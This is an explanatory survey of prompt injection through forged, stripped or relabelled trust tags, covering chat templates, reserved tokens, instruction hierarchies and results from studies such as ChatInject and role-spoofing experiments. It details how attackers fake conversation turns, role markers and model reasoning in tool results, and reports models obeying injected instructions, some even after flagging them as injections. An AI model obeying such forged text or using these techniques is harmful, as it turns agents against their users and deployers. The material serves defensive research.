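# Forging and stripping in-band trust tags through prompt injection

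## Trust tags written into the text, and three ways they fail

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a mailbox, a browser or a payment system. Its standing instructions, the user's requests and the pages it fetches all reach the model as one stream of text. The usual way to help the model distinguish these sources is to label them within the stream, for example with a marker that opens the user's turn, a pair of delimiters around a web page, or a line at the top of a note naming its source. Such a label is an *in-band trust tag*, a claim about source or authority carried in the same text as the content it describes.

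Anyone who can add text to the stream can also add text that looks like a trust tag. This makes tags a target for prompt injection, which means planting text that a model will mistake for an instruction from someone entitled to give one. Tags can also disappear or change without an attack, because models constantly copy, shorten and rewrite what they read.

Prompt injections now appear outside the laboratory. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers build them, cites a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections. It also reports that Google measured a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026.

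### How an agent's input becomes one sequence

A conversation starts out as a list of messages, each with a *role* that names its source. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, has five roles: system for messages from OpenAI, developer for messages from whoever built the application, user for the person using it, assistant for the model's own output, and tool for the output of a program. Many other systems put the developer's instructions in the system role, and people generally call that opening block the *system prompt*. The application, not the model, sets the role of each message.

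A *chat template* turns the list of messages into a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words with an ID number each, and the model receives only this sequence. *Inside the Prompt* (Yeung, 2026), a guide from the AI security company HiddenLayer, describes two steps. The software first converts the text of each message into ordinary tokens. It then joins the messages, putting a start marker and a role name before each one and an end marker after it. The markers are *reserved tokens*, which only the template should insert. In a model with 128,000 ordinary tokens, they might have ID numbers from 128,001 upwards, which the first step never assigns to message text. If someone types the characters of a marker into an email, this procedure splits them into ordinary tokens for punctuation and letters.

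Yeung shows the difference with the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The opening of a system message takes three tokens when the template writes it and thirteen when the same characters come in as plain text, so the model receives different tokens for the genuine markers and the imitation. But the role name between the markers is an ordinary word with the same ID in both versions, and according to Yeung, many models still follow the typed imitation, though less strongly than the genuine version.

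After its first training, a model only continues text. Given a bare greeting, for example, Meta's Llama 3.1-8B continues the passage instead of replying. Developers then train the model further on many conversations in the template's format, which teach it what the markers mean. The template controls where the reserved tokens go, but nothing in the software controls how similar-looking text affects the model.

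### Which role outranks which

Messages from different sources can conflict, so developers train models on an *instruction hierarchy*, a ranking of roles by authority. Yeung describes training the model on conversations in which a user tries to get around the system prompt, paired with replies that follow the system prompt. Developers can extend this method to documents and tool results.

OpenAI calls its ranking of instructions the chain of command. The October 2025 version puts the fixed rules of the Model Spec first, followed by system messages, developer messages, user messages and weak defaults called guidelines. The lowest level, "No Authority", holds tool messages, the assistant's own earlier messages, and quoted or untrusted text inside other messages. The model should gather candidate instructions only from the Spec and from unquoted plain text in system, developer and user messages.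 A command in a web page is not a candidate unless someone with authority has delegated some of that authority to the page.

The rule is harder to apply when a user delegates authority. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the assistant to follow the instructions on a company wiki page, which an intruder has altered to include switching off two-factor authentication. Although the user did delegate authority to the page, OpenAI says the assistant should stop and ask. In another example, a user pastes in an article without quotation marks, and its last line is an instruction to search the user's email. Because the line appears unquoted in the user's message, it counts as the user's own text. OpenAI again says the assistant should ask before taking any consequential action when it is unclear where an instruction came from.

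The current Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as reorganised around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Working from a comparison of the old and new texts, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) judged the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged" in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, which suggests that quoted text and tool output still carry no authority by default. Manipulation by third parties now has its own entry in the list of risks, but OpenAI moved the principle about controlling side effects from the fixed rules to the level that users can override.

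A new part of OpenAI's Model Spec covers context from memory, files and tools. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade report, the model should distinguish what the user said from what the model inferred, and a preference inferred from context must never override an explicit instruction at the same level or above. These rules describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI concedes that its models in production "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

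Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, takes much the same position. Under it, the model should treat instructions inside documents, search results and tool outputs as information to weigh, with no duty to obey them. Damianakis and Psounis combined several vendors' documents into one table that ranks sources by authority. They also put tool outputs, retrieved documents, uploaded files and quoted text at the bottom, along with messages from sub-agents and automatically extracted memories. They stress that the table is a summary and not a standard. Vendors differ, for instance, on how much weight to give the assistant's own earlier turns.

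These rules all rank sources, so a model can apply them only after it has attributed each piece of text to a source. If it mistakes an attacker's text for the user's, it could follow the chain of command exactly and still do what the attacker wants.

### Indirect injection and the attack success rate

Damianakis and Psounis write the model's input as $C = \langle s, u, d \rangle$, where $s$ is the system prompt, $u$ is the user message, and $d$ is data such as retrieved documents, tool outputs and stored memories. The model should follow $s$ and $u$ and treat $d$ purely as data. The attacker writes into $u$ in direct prompt injection and into $d$ in *indirect prompt injection*. An indirect attacker can leave text somewhere the agent will read it, without ever talking to the agent.

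Suppose the attacker inserts a text $x$ of $k$ tokens from the vocabulary $V$, and a judge checks whether the response $R$ meets the attacker's objective $O$. The attacker's problem is then to find the text with the highest chance of success:

$$\sup_{x \in V^k} \Pr[\text{JUDGE}(R, O) = \text{True}]$$

Experiments usually report the *attack success rate*, which is the fraction of attacked trials in which the attacker reached the stated goal. This is an average over the attacks the experimenters tried, so it can be far below the maximum in the formula. Damianakis and Psounis found that about 2% of the distinct submissions to two public contests, LLMail-Inject (where contestants attacked a simulated email assistant) and the SaTML capture-the-flag competition, succeeded, but a real attacker would need only one of those successful submissions.

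Measuring the effect of a forged tag also requires running the same request without the tag. Without that comparison, if the model complies in 40% of trials with the tag, the tag may account for all of that compliance or none of it.

### Tags in the text and labels outside it

The "From" line of an email is a familiar in-band tag. The sender's software fills it in and the basic mail protocol does not check it, so a forger can type any name there. The receiving server, however, can log which machine connected to it, and no sender can edit that log. The log entry corresponds to a *platform-held label*, a source label that the surrounding software stores outside the text, where the model cannot write to it.

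Agents often have both a platform-held label and an in-band tag for the same message. The platform-held label is the role field, which the application sets in the message list. The chat template then copies the role into the token sequence, and the model receives only that in-band copy. Developers also add their own tags. Yeung describes system prompts that use XML-style tags to separate rules, facts about the user and the user's query. These tags have no reserved tokens and consist of ordinary characters that any web page or email can contain.

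*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how agent systems record what they did, distinguishes *provenance origin*, which is how a record comes into being, from *trace assurance*, which is its protection against later modification. An in-band tag is weak on both, since whoever writes the text can produce one and whoever rewrites the text can alter it. A platform-held label is better on origin because software creates it when the text arrives. It still needs protection, and Wang and colleagues found little reporting of tamper-evident records in the 71 works they reviewed. Such a label can establish that a text came in through the mailbox, but not that the text is true.

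### One payment, three failures

Suppose a company's agent handles supplier accounts, and a supplier's email arrives with new bank details. The agent saves the new account number in a note, with a tag marking it as unconfirmed information from an email. A week later, a new session of the agent, with no memory of the email, opens the note and has to decide whether to pay an invoice to the new account. If the tag is intact, the agent has good reason to check with someone first.

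*Forging* means that untrusted text imitates a tag that only a trusted party should be able to write. Here a fraudster sends the email and, below the bank details, adds a passage formatted like a message from the company's finance manager confirming the change. If the model attributes that passage to the manager, the attack is *role spoofing*, a kind of forging that gives text the standing of a more privileged role. The agent then saves the account as confirmed because it relied on a forged tag, though the model may have kept its records faithfully.

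To forge a trust tag, an attacker must control some text that the agent reads and must know or guess what a trusted tag looks like. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent's software or its stored notes. Learning or guessing the tag's format is easy. Yeung reports that markers borrowed from other companies' models, and even invented ones, can pass for a system header. When HiddenLayer assessed the coding tool Cursor, it learned the names of the developer's tags from a leaked system prompt and could then imitate them from inside a code repository.

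*Stripping* happens when a model copies, summarises or rewrites text and loses its true tag. The agent's note was correct when saved, but before the payment is due, the agent condenses its notes on all suppliers into one page and keeps only the account number for this one. The same thing can happen during *compaction*, when a model-written summary replaces the earlier part of a long session. Every remaining word may be accurate, but nothing in the later session shows that the number came from an unconfirmed email.

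An attacker who hopes for stripping needs to control only the content, which must survive the rewriting. Even without an attacker, an honest supplier's email can lose its tag in the same way, and the next email, from a fraudster, will go through the same process that dropped the tag.

*Relabelling* replaces the true tag with one that claims a different source, usually a more trusted one. Suppose the finance manager had asked the agent that morning to update the supplier's file. When the agent condenses its notes, it merges the request with the email and records that the finance manager supplied the new account. A tag persists, but it is no longer accurate. An attacker can encourage this with wording that makes sources easy to confuse. A model can also make the mistake unprompted, so the attacker again needs to control only the content.

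Stripping or relabelling is called *laundering* when it makes untrusted content look as if it came from a trusted source, whether or not anyone intended it. Relabelling is harder for software to catch than stripping. A program can stop a stripped note before it reaches the payment session by refusing any note without a source line. But a note that names the wrong person, or one that relies on a forgery, has a well-formed source line and passes this check.

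According to KIberblick, OpenAI's new Model Spec gives a similar example, an agent that pays invoices automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. This rule is sensible and doesn't require the agent to judge who wrote what, but the paying session must know that the details are new. If the note describes the account as long established, and the agent has no earlier payments to compare it with, nothing will prompt the agent to ask.

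### Forging in the PIAtlas taxonomy

Damianakis and Psounis published PIAtlas, their taxonomy of prompt injections, in October 2026. It sorts attacks by how the injected text is built, not by how it arrives or what it asks for. They treat a model as making six decisions about any instruction, each based on a different part of the text, and define one class of attack for each part. *Instruction manipulation* targets the command itself, *obfuscation* how readable the text is when inspected, *social engineering* the reason to comply, *scenario framing* the supposed situation, and *output coercion* the form of the reply. Forging trust tags belongs to the sixth class, *structural spoofing*, which targets the apparent source.

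Structural spoofing comprises five techniques: fake delimiters, fake control tokens, text disguised as a trusted data field, invented turns of dialogue and fake tool results. An email that uses a fake role marker to claim its author is the finance manager is structural spoofing, whereas an email that makes the same claim in a plain sentence is social engineering. Only structural spoofing is forging in the sense used here, although real attacks often do both at once.

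The taxonomy also gives a rough idea of how common forging is. A language model labelled 8,663 attack templates, and its class labels agreed closely with those the first author gave a sample of 300 without seeing the model's labels (an F1 score, a standard measure of agreement, of 0.97 out of 1). Structural spoofing appeared in 35% of the 4,663 templates from published benchmarks and in 76% of a sample of 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, where contestants could adapt to live defences. The gap suggests that people facing a defended system forge structure more readily than benchmark designers do, though the two collections differ in other ways and the LLMail-Inject figure mixes several scenarios and levels of defence. Both percentages measure how often attackers tried structural spoofing, not how often it succeeded, and most of the LLMail-Inject attempts failed.

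Only eight of the 29 earlier classifications that Damianakis and Psounis compare in detail have a category for structural spoofing, and those of the US standards institute NIST and the security foundation OWASP are not among them. PIAtlas has no separate class for stripping or relabelling. It describes text that an attacker writes, whereas a model can drop a tag when it writes a summary, sometimes with no attack in the input.

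## Forged conversation turns

An attacker who wants to pose as the user can write a fake user turn inside a document. In the supplier's email, for example, the chat template marks the whole email as a tool message, but the fraudster has put an imitation end marker halfway down. After it come an imitation start marker, the role name "user", and a request to pay the new account, worded as the finance manager would word it. A model that accepts these markers as real will treat the tool's turn as finished and the request as the user's.

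*Agent Against Agent* (2026), which presents an automated system for attacking agents in tests, describes this as forging a change of channel, in which the data appears to end and a user message appears to begin. Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, also forge a reply from the assistant, so the model receives a false conversation history as well as a false user message. In both versions, the platform-held label is still correctly "tool", and only the in-band copy is misleading.

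### Real markers and look-alikes

A forged marker can reach the model as ordinary text or as the reserved token. If the software converts each message to tokens before it adds the markers, as in Yeung's account, a marker typed into an email stays ordinary text. Other software joins everything into one long text before converting it. The tokenizer, the program that does the converting, then cannot distinguish a marker the template added from one that came in with the email, and it turns both into the reserved token.

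In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this on vLLM 0.11.0, a common program for running open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They put six chat and tool markers into user messages and tool results, and all six reached the model as reserved tokens. The logs show the same text whether the model receives reserved tokens or ordinary ones.

The attacker controls only the characters. Whoever runs the tokenizer decides whether the model receives a real reserved token or a look-alike.

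### What a forged turn adds to an injection

Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) compared injections with and without forged turns in *ChatInject*. Their plain attack put an emphatic order to ignore all earlier instructions and the attacker's request into a tool result. The forged version used the same words but wrapped the order in the target model's markers for a system message and the request in its markers for a user message. Any difference in success therefore comes from the markers and role names.

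They used two benchmarks. InjecAgent gives the agent one simulated tool result and checks whether it then calls the attacker's tool. AgentDojo runs complete tasks, here in banking, travel and Slack settings, and an attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out every step the attacker wanted. The main test covered six open-weight models: Qwen3-235B, GPT-oss-120b, Llama-4-Maverick, GLM-4.5, Kimi-K2 and Grok-2. On AgentDojo, the plain attack succeeded in 5.18% of trials on average and the forged version in 32.05%. On InjecAgent, the averages were 15.13% for the plain attack and 45.90% for the forged one.

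The effect varied widely between models. On AgentDojo, forging raised the attack success rate from 0.3% to 51.4% for GPT-oss-120b and from 1.0% to 17.2% for Llama-4-Maverick. On InjecAgent, Grok-2's rate barely changed (16.5% to 17.7%). Chang and colleagues suggest this is because its template separates roles only lightly, which leaves a forger little to imitate. Agents also completed fewer of the users' own tasks under the forged attack. On AgentDojo, Qwen3-235B completed 50.9% of them under the plain attack and 28.3% under the forged one.

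In a second experiment, the injected text was a seven-turn conversation in which an invented user and assistant gradually agree that the attacker's request is reasonable. Averaged across both benchmarks, the attack succeeded in 13.8% of trials when the role names were written as plain words and 45.6% when the model's own markers surrounded each turn. The markers made less difference in some cases, such as Kimi-K2 on AgentDojo, where they added only 1.6 percentage points.

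Chang and colleagues also attacked three closed models, whose templates are secret, using templates from open-weight models. Templates from the target model's own company often worked. On AgentDojo, the GPT-oss template raised the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 6.4% to 40.1%, and the Grok-2 template raised it against Grok-3 from 8.2% to 37.0%. Google's Gemma 3 template raised it against Gemini 2.5 Pro only from 8.2% to 10.3%, though it had a larger effect on InjecAgent.

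Deng and colleagues later reran ChatInject on AgentDojo against a set of mostly closed GPT, Qwen and Gemini models. It averaged 38.46%, slightly below the 39.86% of their baseline injection. Because that baseline already puts the attacker's instruction between tags of its own, the comparison doesn't show that forged markers are useless. Their own forged turns, optimised by automated search, averaged 79.76%. They also tested 942 commercial agents and found more than 70 vendor-confirmed vulnerabilities to this kind of attack.

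These experiments don't show whether the models responded to reserved tokens or to the characters that spell the markers. Chang and colleagues ran everything through a hosted service, which accepts text and doesn't reveal how it is tokenized. In one test, they respelled the templates with Unicode lookalikes, and the attack's success rate on AgentDojo fell to 17.5% for Qwen3-235B, 0.3% for GPT-oss-120b and 1.5% for Llama-4-Maverick, almost the same as the plain attack. But the respelling changed both the characters and the tokens, so either change could explain the fall.

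### The same text under two encodings

Zhan and colleagues separated the two explanations by keeping every character of an attack the same and changing only how the forged markers were encoded. They could do this because they ran open-weight models themselves and could give each one its token IDs directly.

This comparison has a complication. Encoding the markers as ordinary tokens makes the input longer, by between 7 and 33 tokens, and odd tokenisation can change a model's behaviour by itself. Zhan and colleagues therefore added a control that keeps the reserved tokens but breaks up ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result until the total length is the same. They call the difference in success the *identity gap*:

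$$\Delta = \text{ASR}(\text{Matched}) - \text{ASR}(\text{Split})$$

ASR is the attack success rate. Matched is the control with reserved tokens, and Split uses only ordinary tokens. Matched and Split have identical text and the same number of tokens.

Each forged block closed the tool's turn, opened a system turn containing the attacker's instruction, and reopened a user turn. In the main test, the attacker wanted a harmful action in 400 InjecAgent cases and the user's data in another 400. Zhan and colleagues ran every case three to five times and accepted a gap only if it was statistically significant in every run. The table gives success rates in percent. "Plain words" is the same injection with role names such as "System:" but no markers.

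| Model | Attacker's aim | Reserved tokens | Matched | Split | Plain words | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | harm | 84.8 | 83.4 | 75.3 | 20.4 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | data | 90.9 | 90.0 | 89.5 | 41.6 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | harm | 98.2 | 97.8 | 39.7 | 51.6 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | data | 99.5 | 99.2 | 49.1 | 53.4 | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | harm | 71.5 | 71.1 | 11.1 | 0.0 | 60.0 |
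| GLM-4.5 | data | 92.3 | 92.7 | 27.2 | 8.0 | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | harm | 85.0 | 84.8 | 26.2 | 31.1 | 58.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | data | 76.9 | 78.6 | 39.3 | 57.8 | 39.3 |

The extra tokens made almost no difference, since Matched stayed within 1.7 points of the original attack throughout. Removing the reserved tokens lowered success by 39 to 66 points on three of the four model families, although the text was the same. On Llama-3.1-8B and Seed-OSS-36B, look-alike markers did worse than plain role names, so the spelling of the markers gave the attacker no advantage on those two models.

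Qwen3-8B is the exception. Its gap was 8 points for harmful actions and indistinguishable from zero for data theft, and look-alike markers beat plain words by about 50 points. This model is sensitive to the markers' spelling. When Zhan and colleagues capitalised the first letter of each look-alike marker, success fell by 39 points on Qwen3-8B and changed by less than 10 on the other models.

The exception also depends on the set-up. Qwen3-8B normally writes out some reasoning before it acts. With the reasoning switched off, the look-alike attack's success rate fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, while the versions with reserved tokens remained effective, and the gap grew to 50 points. The model seems to need its reasoning to work out from the text alone that a new turn has begun. With the reasoning on, a different forged block, which ended with the start of a compliant assistant reply, gave a gap of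 19 points. The larger Qwen3-32B had a gap of 18 points with the original block.

Zhan and colleagues then tested which property of a reserved token matters. A model converts every token into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it, and they replaced only the vectors at the marker positions. On Llama-3.1-8B, substituting the vector of a different reserved token left the attack at 96.1%, and using that of the nearest ordinary token left it at 98.4%. Averaging the vectors of the marker's ordinary pieces gave only 58.4%. So the effect comes from the vector and can survive a change of token. Training probably strengthens the effect, since in three pairs of models, the version trained for conversation favoured reserved markers more than the base version did.

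InjecAgent stops at the next tool call, so the group also ran whole tasks in AgentDojo. Over 409 pairs of user and attacker tasks, the gap was 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 on Qwen3-32B. A second set of 224 pairs added Llama-3.1-8B and Seed-OSS-36B. The gap was positive in all ten combinations of model and setting, but only six showed a significant gap in every run. The gaps are smaller than in InjecAgent partly because attacks succeed less often in AgentDojo. In its banking tasks, for instance, the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 22.5% with reserved tokens to 6.7% without them.

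### Markers that the standard setting misses

Someone who runs an open-weight model can stop most of these markers from reaching the model as reserved tokens. Tokenizers from Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing such models, have an option that encodes the text of special tokens as ordinary characters. The option covers only tokens that the model's configuration file declares special. Many files declare the role markers special but list the markers around tool calls and tool results as ordinary additions to the vocabulary. The option then leaves the tool markers as single tokens and gives no error message.

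Zhan and colleagues checked the 400 most-downloaded chat models on the platform, which use 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of these configurations, covering 255 models, the option missed at least one tool-protocol token that an attacker could insert, and usually four. Some popular families, including Llama-3.1 and GPT-oss, had no such tokens. The count includes the markers around a model's reasoning.

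A forger can exploit these tokens, but with less success. Zhan and colleagues used only tool-protocol tokens to forge a block that closed one tool result and opened a second, false one. On the four models they tested, encoding the tokens as ordinary text lowered the block's success rate by 9 to 20 points. Even with its reserved tokens intact, the block succeeded 18 to 51 points less often than the forged system turn. A deployer who switches the option on therefore closes the more dangerous channel but leaves open the one through which untrusted text usually arrives.

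### Forged users compared with real ones

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, tested newer closed models and used a different comparison. An agent may refuse an attacker's request because the forgery failed, or because it would refuse that request from anyone. Some AgentDojo tasks look obviously malicious, such as forwarding a security code to a stranger and deleting the evidence. A low attack success rate on these tasks is weak evidence of whether the model correctly identified the speaker.

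They therefore measured how often each model carried out the attacker's task when the real user asked for it. For each model, they drew more than a hundred random pairs of user and attacker tasks from AgentDojo's workspace tasks. In the control, the user asked for the first task and, once it was finished, the second. In the attack, the user asked only for the first task, and a tool result contained a forged exchange in which the assistant answered and the user asked for the second. The last column of the table comes from a simpler test of their own.

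| Model | Real user asks | Injected | Ratio | Simple testbed, injected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96.2% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63.1% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 103.6% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 65.9% | 98.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96.3% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 92.6% | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | – | – | – | 98.5% |

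Claude Opus 5 shows why the ratio matters. Its attack success rate was only 29.7%, but it did the same tasks for a real user just 28.6% of the time, so it obeyed forged users about as often as real ones. (Edelman and colleagues attribute the ratio's excess over 100% to sampling error.) Claude Sonnet 5 had a higher attack success rate, 43.2%, but it obeyed real users in 65.5% of trials, so it did treat forged users differently. Opus 5 is therefore easier to deceive about who is speaking, even though it is safer by success rate. A company choosing a model would care about both measures, since the success rate counts the harmful actions that actually happen.

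The simpler testbed removes the question of whether a model is willing to do the attacker's task. It has 24 tasks in five settings, covering bank accounts, documents, calendars, email and climate control. In each task the agent reads something with one tool and then takes one action with another, and any task can serve as the user's or the attacker's. Without an attack, every model chose the right action more than 95% of the time. With a forged turn in the first tool result, Gemini 3.1 Pro did the attacker's task in 72.5% of trials, and every other model did it in more than 95%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's AgentDojo ratio was 96.3%, so there is little reason to think it is resistant in general.

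For these figures, Edelman and colleagues made the permissive assumption that the attacker's text enters the tool result exactly as written, with nothing escaped. *Escaping* means rewriting characters such as quotation marks and line breaks so that they can't be read as structure. AgentDojo's default software writes tool results in a format called YAML, which does this automatically, so the rates in the table aren't comparable with published AgentDojo results such as ChatInject's. However, Edelman and colleagues report that the markers in their attacks reached the models as ordinary characters, not as reserved tokens.

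Part of the experiment was repeated under stricter conditions. With the default YAML format, forged turns worked on GPT-5.4 at 86.6% of the rate for real users, but the attack failed on Claude Opus 5. With JSON, another common format, and with line breaks and quotation marks escaped, the ratios were 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Opus 5. Escaping lowered the ratios somewhat, but for Opus 5 the choice of format mattered more.

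### Deleting only the tags

A high ratio means that a model obeyed a forged user about as readily as a real one. The ratio doesn't isolate the effect of the imitation markers, because Edelman and colleagues also worded their forged exchanges like real requests and didn't test the same wording without the markers.

Dave Fisher, who runs a one-person company working on alignment, ran that comparison on 42 models in about 5,000 trials and posted the results on the forum LessWrong. In the main version, the user asks about the weather, and the tool returns it followed by an instruction to ignore the question and reply only with a fixed nonsense phrase. Claude Opus 5 obeyed in 0 of 6 trials when the instruction appeared without tags in the tool result, and in 6 of 6 when it came in a real user message. It obeyed 33% of the time when generic imitation tags surrounded the instruction, and 83% of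 the time with markers in the style of Meta's Llama 3. When Fisher deleted only the tags, the rate returned to 0%.

Fisher ran only six trials per model and condition, so the two percentages represent two and five successes. A difference of two successes to none could easily be chance, but five to none is harder to attribute to chance. Pooling the models gives thirty or more trials per tag style, so the data support general claims better than claims about any one model.

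The same control gave different results for other models. Mistral Large 3 obeyed all six styles of forged tag, but it also obeyed the untagged instruction, so the tags did not raise its compliance. The small Gemma 3 4B resisted both the tagged and untagged instructions. Compliance also depended on the request. Without any forged turn, a calm note asking the model to include the phrase in its answer succeeded in 85 of 96 trials, against 33 of 96 for a calm instruction to drop the user's question. Fisher's forged turns all made the second, more demanding kind of request. The first kind would have left little room for a tag to raise the success rate.

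A model can also obey injected text after recognizing it as an injection. In Fisher's tests, the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 noted in its reasoning that the text was a prompt injection in 62 of 86 trials, and it still complied 39 times. Fisher's explanation is that the model was guessing how it was expected to respond. That is easier to guess with a nonsense phrase than with realistic tasks like those in AgentDojo.

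### Whether forgery needs the reserved token

The studies seem to disagree about whether the attack needs reserved tokens. According to Zhan and colleagues, Deng and colleagues split the role markers into single characters on Qwen3-8B and found that the probability of the attacker's tool call fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. They concluded that the attack relies on text that looks like tags and does not need special tokens.

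Zhan and colleagues repeated the measurement on their own cases and got nearly the same result, but they attribute it to a ceiling effect. Deng and colleagues had kept only cases where the attack already worked, and in every such case on Qwen3-8B the probability started above 99%. The same splitting reduced the rate of completed attacks on that model by 54 points. On Llama-3.1-8B, even the original measure dropped by 40 points. The measurement also begins after the model is forced to start a tool call and records only which tool it picks, so it misses every trial in which the model would have called no tool.

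That rules out the null result as evidence, but it doesn't refute the view behind it. Edelman and colleagues cite Zhan and colleagues and reply that modern models, including closed ones, remain vulnerable to look-alike markers "when implemented correctly". *Agent Against Agent* reports the same of GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which treated imitation markers in a tool result as a new user turn even though they were not real control tokens. Fisher's result with Opus 5 is also consistent with this, because Llama 3's markers are presumably not reserved tokens in a Claude model and so must have worked as ordinary text.

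Zhan and colleagues measured how much success one fixed forged text lost without its reserved tokens, and found that it lost most of it on three of four model families. Edelman and colleagues tested whether a forgery could succeed without those tokens at all, and found that it usually could. Both findings can be true, particularly since Zhan and colleagues used a single block of text on open-weight models, while Edelman and colleagues wrote a full false exchange for closed ones.

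Another experiment by Zhan and colleagues supports this reading. They encoded all the reserved markers as ordinary text and let an attacker try more than a hundred alternative spellings on each model. For attacks aimed at harmful actions, the success rate with the best spelling came within 2 to 12 points of the undefended rate on all four models. On three of them, the best spelling used ordinary tokens whose vectors lie close to those of the real markers. A reserved token therefore makes a crude forgery effective, but an attacker who can test many variants may not need one.

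The size of the effect in closed models is still unknown. Their services accept text and convert it to token IDs internally, so only the vendors could run the fixed-text comparison on Claude, GPT or Gemini.

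## Why models accept a forged role

Forged turns made of ordinary characters worked on every model that Edelman and colleagues tested, so these models must also rely on evidence other than reserved tokens to identify who is speaking. A model could identify the sender of any message by finding the most recent reserved token that opens a message and reading the role name after it. If the software keeps reserved tokens out of message text, nothing in an email or web page can mislead a model that follows only this rule.

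Edelman and colleagues divide that evidence into two kinds. *Content cues* are the text's style and meaning. For example, a short request sounds like it came from a user, while a block of structured data looks like program output. *Structure cues* are the markers, role names and layout around the text. The simple rule also uses structure, but only reserved tokens count as message boundaries. Under a looser version, anything resembling a marker would count.

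### Three rules that agree on ordinary conversations

Even a tiny network can follow the simple rule. Edelman and colleagues designed a transformer with two layers and proved that it can follow any of three rules, depending on its settings. Transformers are the standard type of network for language models. In each layer, every position collects information from earlier positions, and *attention weights* determine how much it takes from each.

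The first layer of their network summarises the content near each position. It gives each token $x$ a score

$$\ell(x) = \log \frac{D_u(x)}{D_t(x)}$$

where $D_u(x)$ and $D_t(x)$ are the token's probabilities in user and tool messages, so words typical of users score above zero. This layer also records whether a start marker, real or fake, comes just before. The second layer then computes

$$z = \sum_j a_j\,[(1-w)\,C_j + w\,r_j]$$

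Here $a_j$ is the attention weight on position $j$, $C_j$ is the average content score around that position, and $r_j$ is $+1$ for the role name "user", $-1$ for "tool" and 0 for any other token. The network attributes the message to the user if $z$ is positive and to the tool if $z$ is negative.

The setting $w$ controls how much the network relies on role names rather than content, from content alone at $w = 0$ to role names alone at $w = 1$. Another setting, $\eta$, controls how much attention goes to role names that follow a fake marker. Setting $\eta = 0$ gives the simple rule, in which fake markers are ignored, while $\eta = 1$ makes them count as much as real ones.

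| Rule | Ordinary conversation | Misleading content | Fake markers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content only | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Any marker ($\eta = 1$) | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Reserved markers only ($\eta = 0$) | right | right | right | right |

The last two rows hold for every conversation up to a fixed length. The first row holds with high probability if the message contains enough telling words.

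In a conversation without fake markers, changing $\eta$ does not affect what the network computes. Ordinary training conversations therefore don't favour the simple rule over its looser version, and content cues usually give the right answer in them too. Edelman and colleagues conclude that role spoofing is a failure of generalisation, because several rules fit the training data and a model can learn one that breaks on forged input. Their proof shows that a small network can implement the correct rule, but not which rule a real model learns.

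### Style against tags

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that content cues, above all style, usually outweigh tags when a model judges where text came from. They use *role confusion* to mean that a model attributes text to the source it sounds like, whatever tags surround it. They measured this with *role probes*, simple classifiers that estimate a token's role from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token.

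Real conversations are poor training data for such a probe because text in user tags usually also sounds like a user. Ye and colleagues instead took web text with no particular speaker and put the same passages inside the tags for each role: system, user, assistant, tool and the model's own reasoning. They also added filler so that a passage's position did not indicate its role. Only the tags differed, so the probe had to learn how a tag affects the activations of the text inside it.

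Ye and colleagues first applied the probes to a conversation with gpt-oss-20b about gardening. With the correct tags in place, the probes assigned the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. When they removed every tag, the average was 83%. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, it was 85%, and the probability of the reasoning being user text was only 2%.

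In a larger test on four open-weight models, Ye and colleagues moved 200 conversations into tool tags to imitate an indirect injection. The probes still gave the users' messages a 76% to 88% probability of being user text, only 3 to 12 percentage points lower than with the correct tags.

The style of the forged text also affected whether models accepted it. One of their attacks passes off untrusted text as the model's own reasoning, which models tend to trust. When a second model rewrote each forgery to keep its argument but remove phrasing typical of the target model's reasoning, average attack success across six OpenAI models fell from 61% to 10%. The quality of the argument mattered much less. Forgeries with absurd justifications succeeded in 60% of trials, compared with 63% for those with plausible ones.

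On gpt-oss-20b, the probe's average probability that the forged text was reasoning also fell, from 79% before the rewrite to 29% after it. The model's genuine reasoning scored 68%, lower than the forged text before the rewrite. Across 626 attempts, the attack succeeded 9% of the time in the group with the lowest readings and 90% in the group with the highest.

In *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*, an informal account of the same work, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) add that replacing one two-word phrase lowered the attack's success by 19%. They also report that closed frontier models now mostly resist forged reasoning. They think these models have learned to distrust reasoning that doesn't sound like their own, which would mean the models still judge by style, but more strictly.

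### Who said what

Edelman and colleagues separated content from structure in an experiment called "Who Said What". They gave a model a finished conversation, picked a few words that appeared in it exactly once, and asked whether the message containing them was a tool result. They compared the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" with the correct answer. The model had no task to carry out, so its tendency to obey an attacker couldn't affect the answer.

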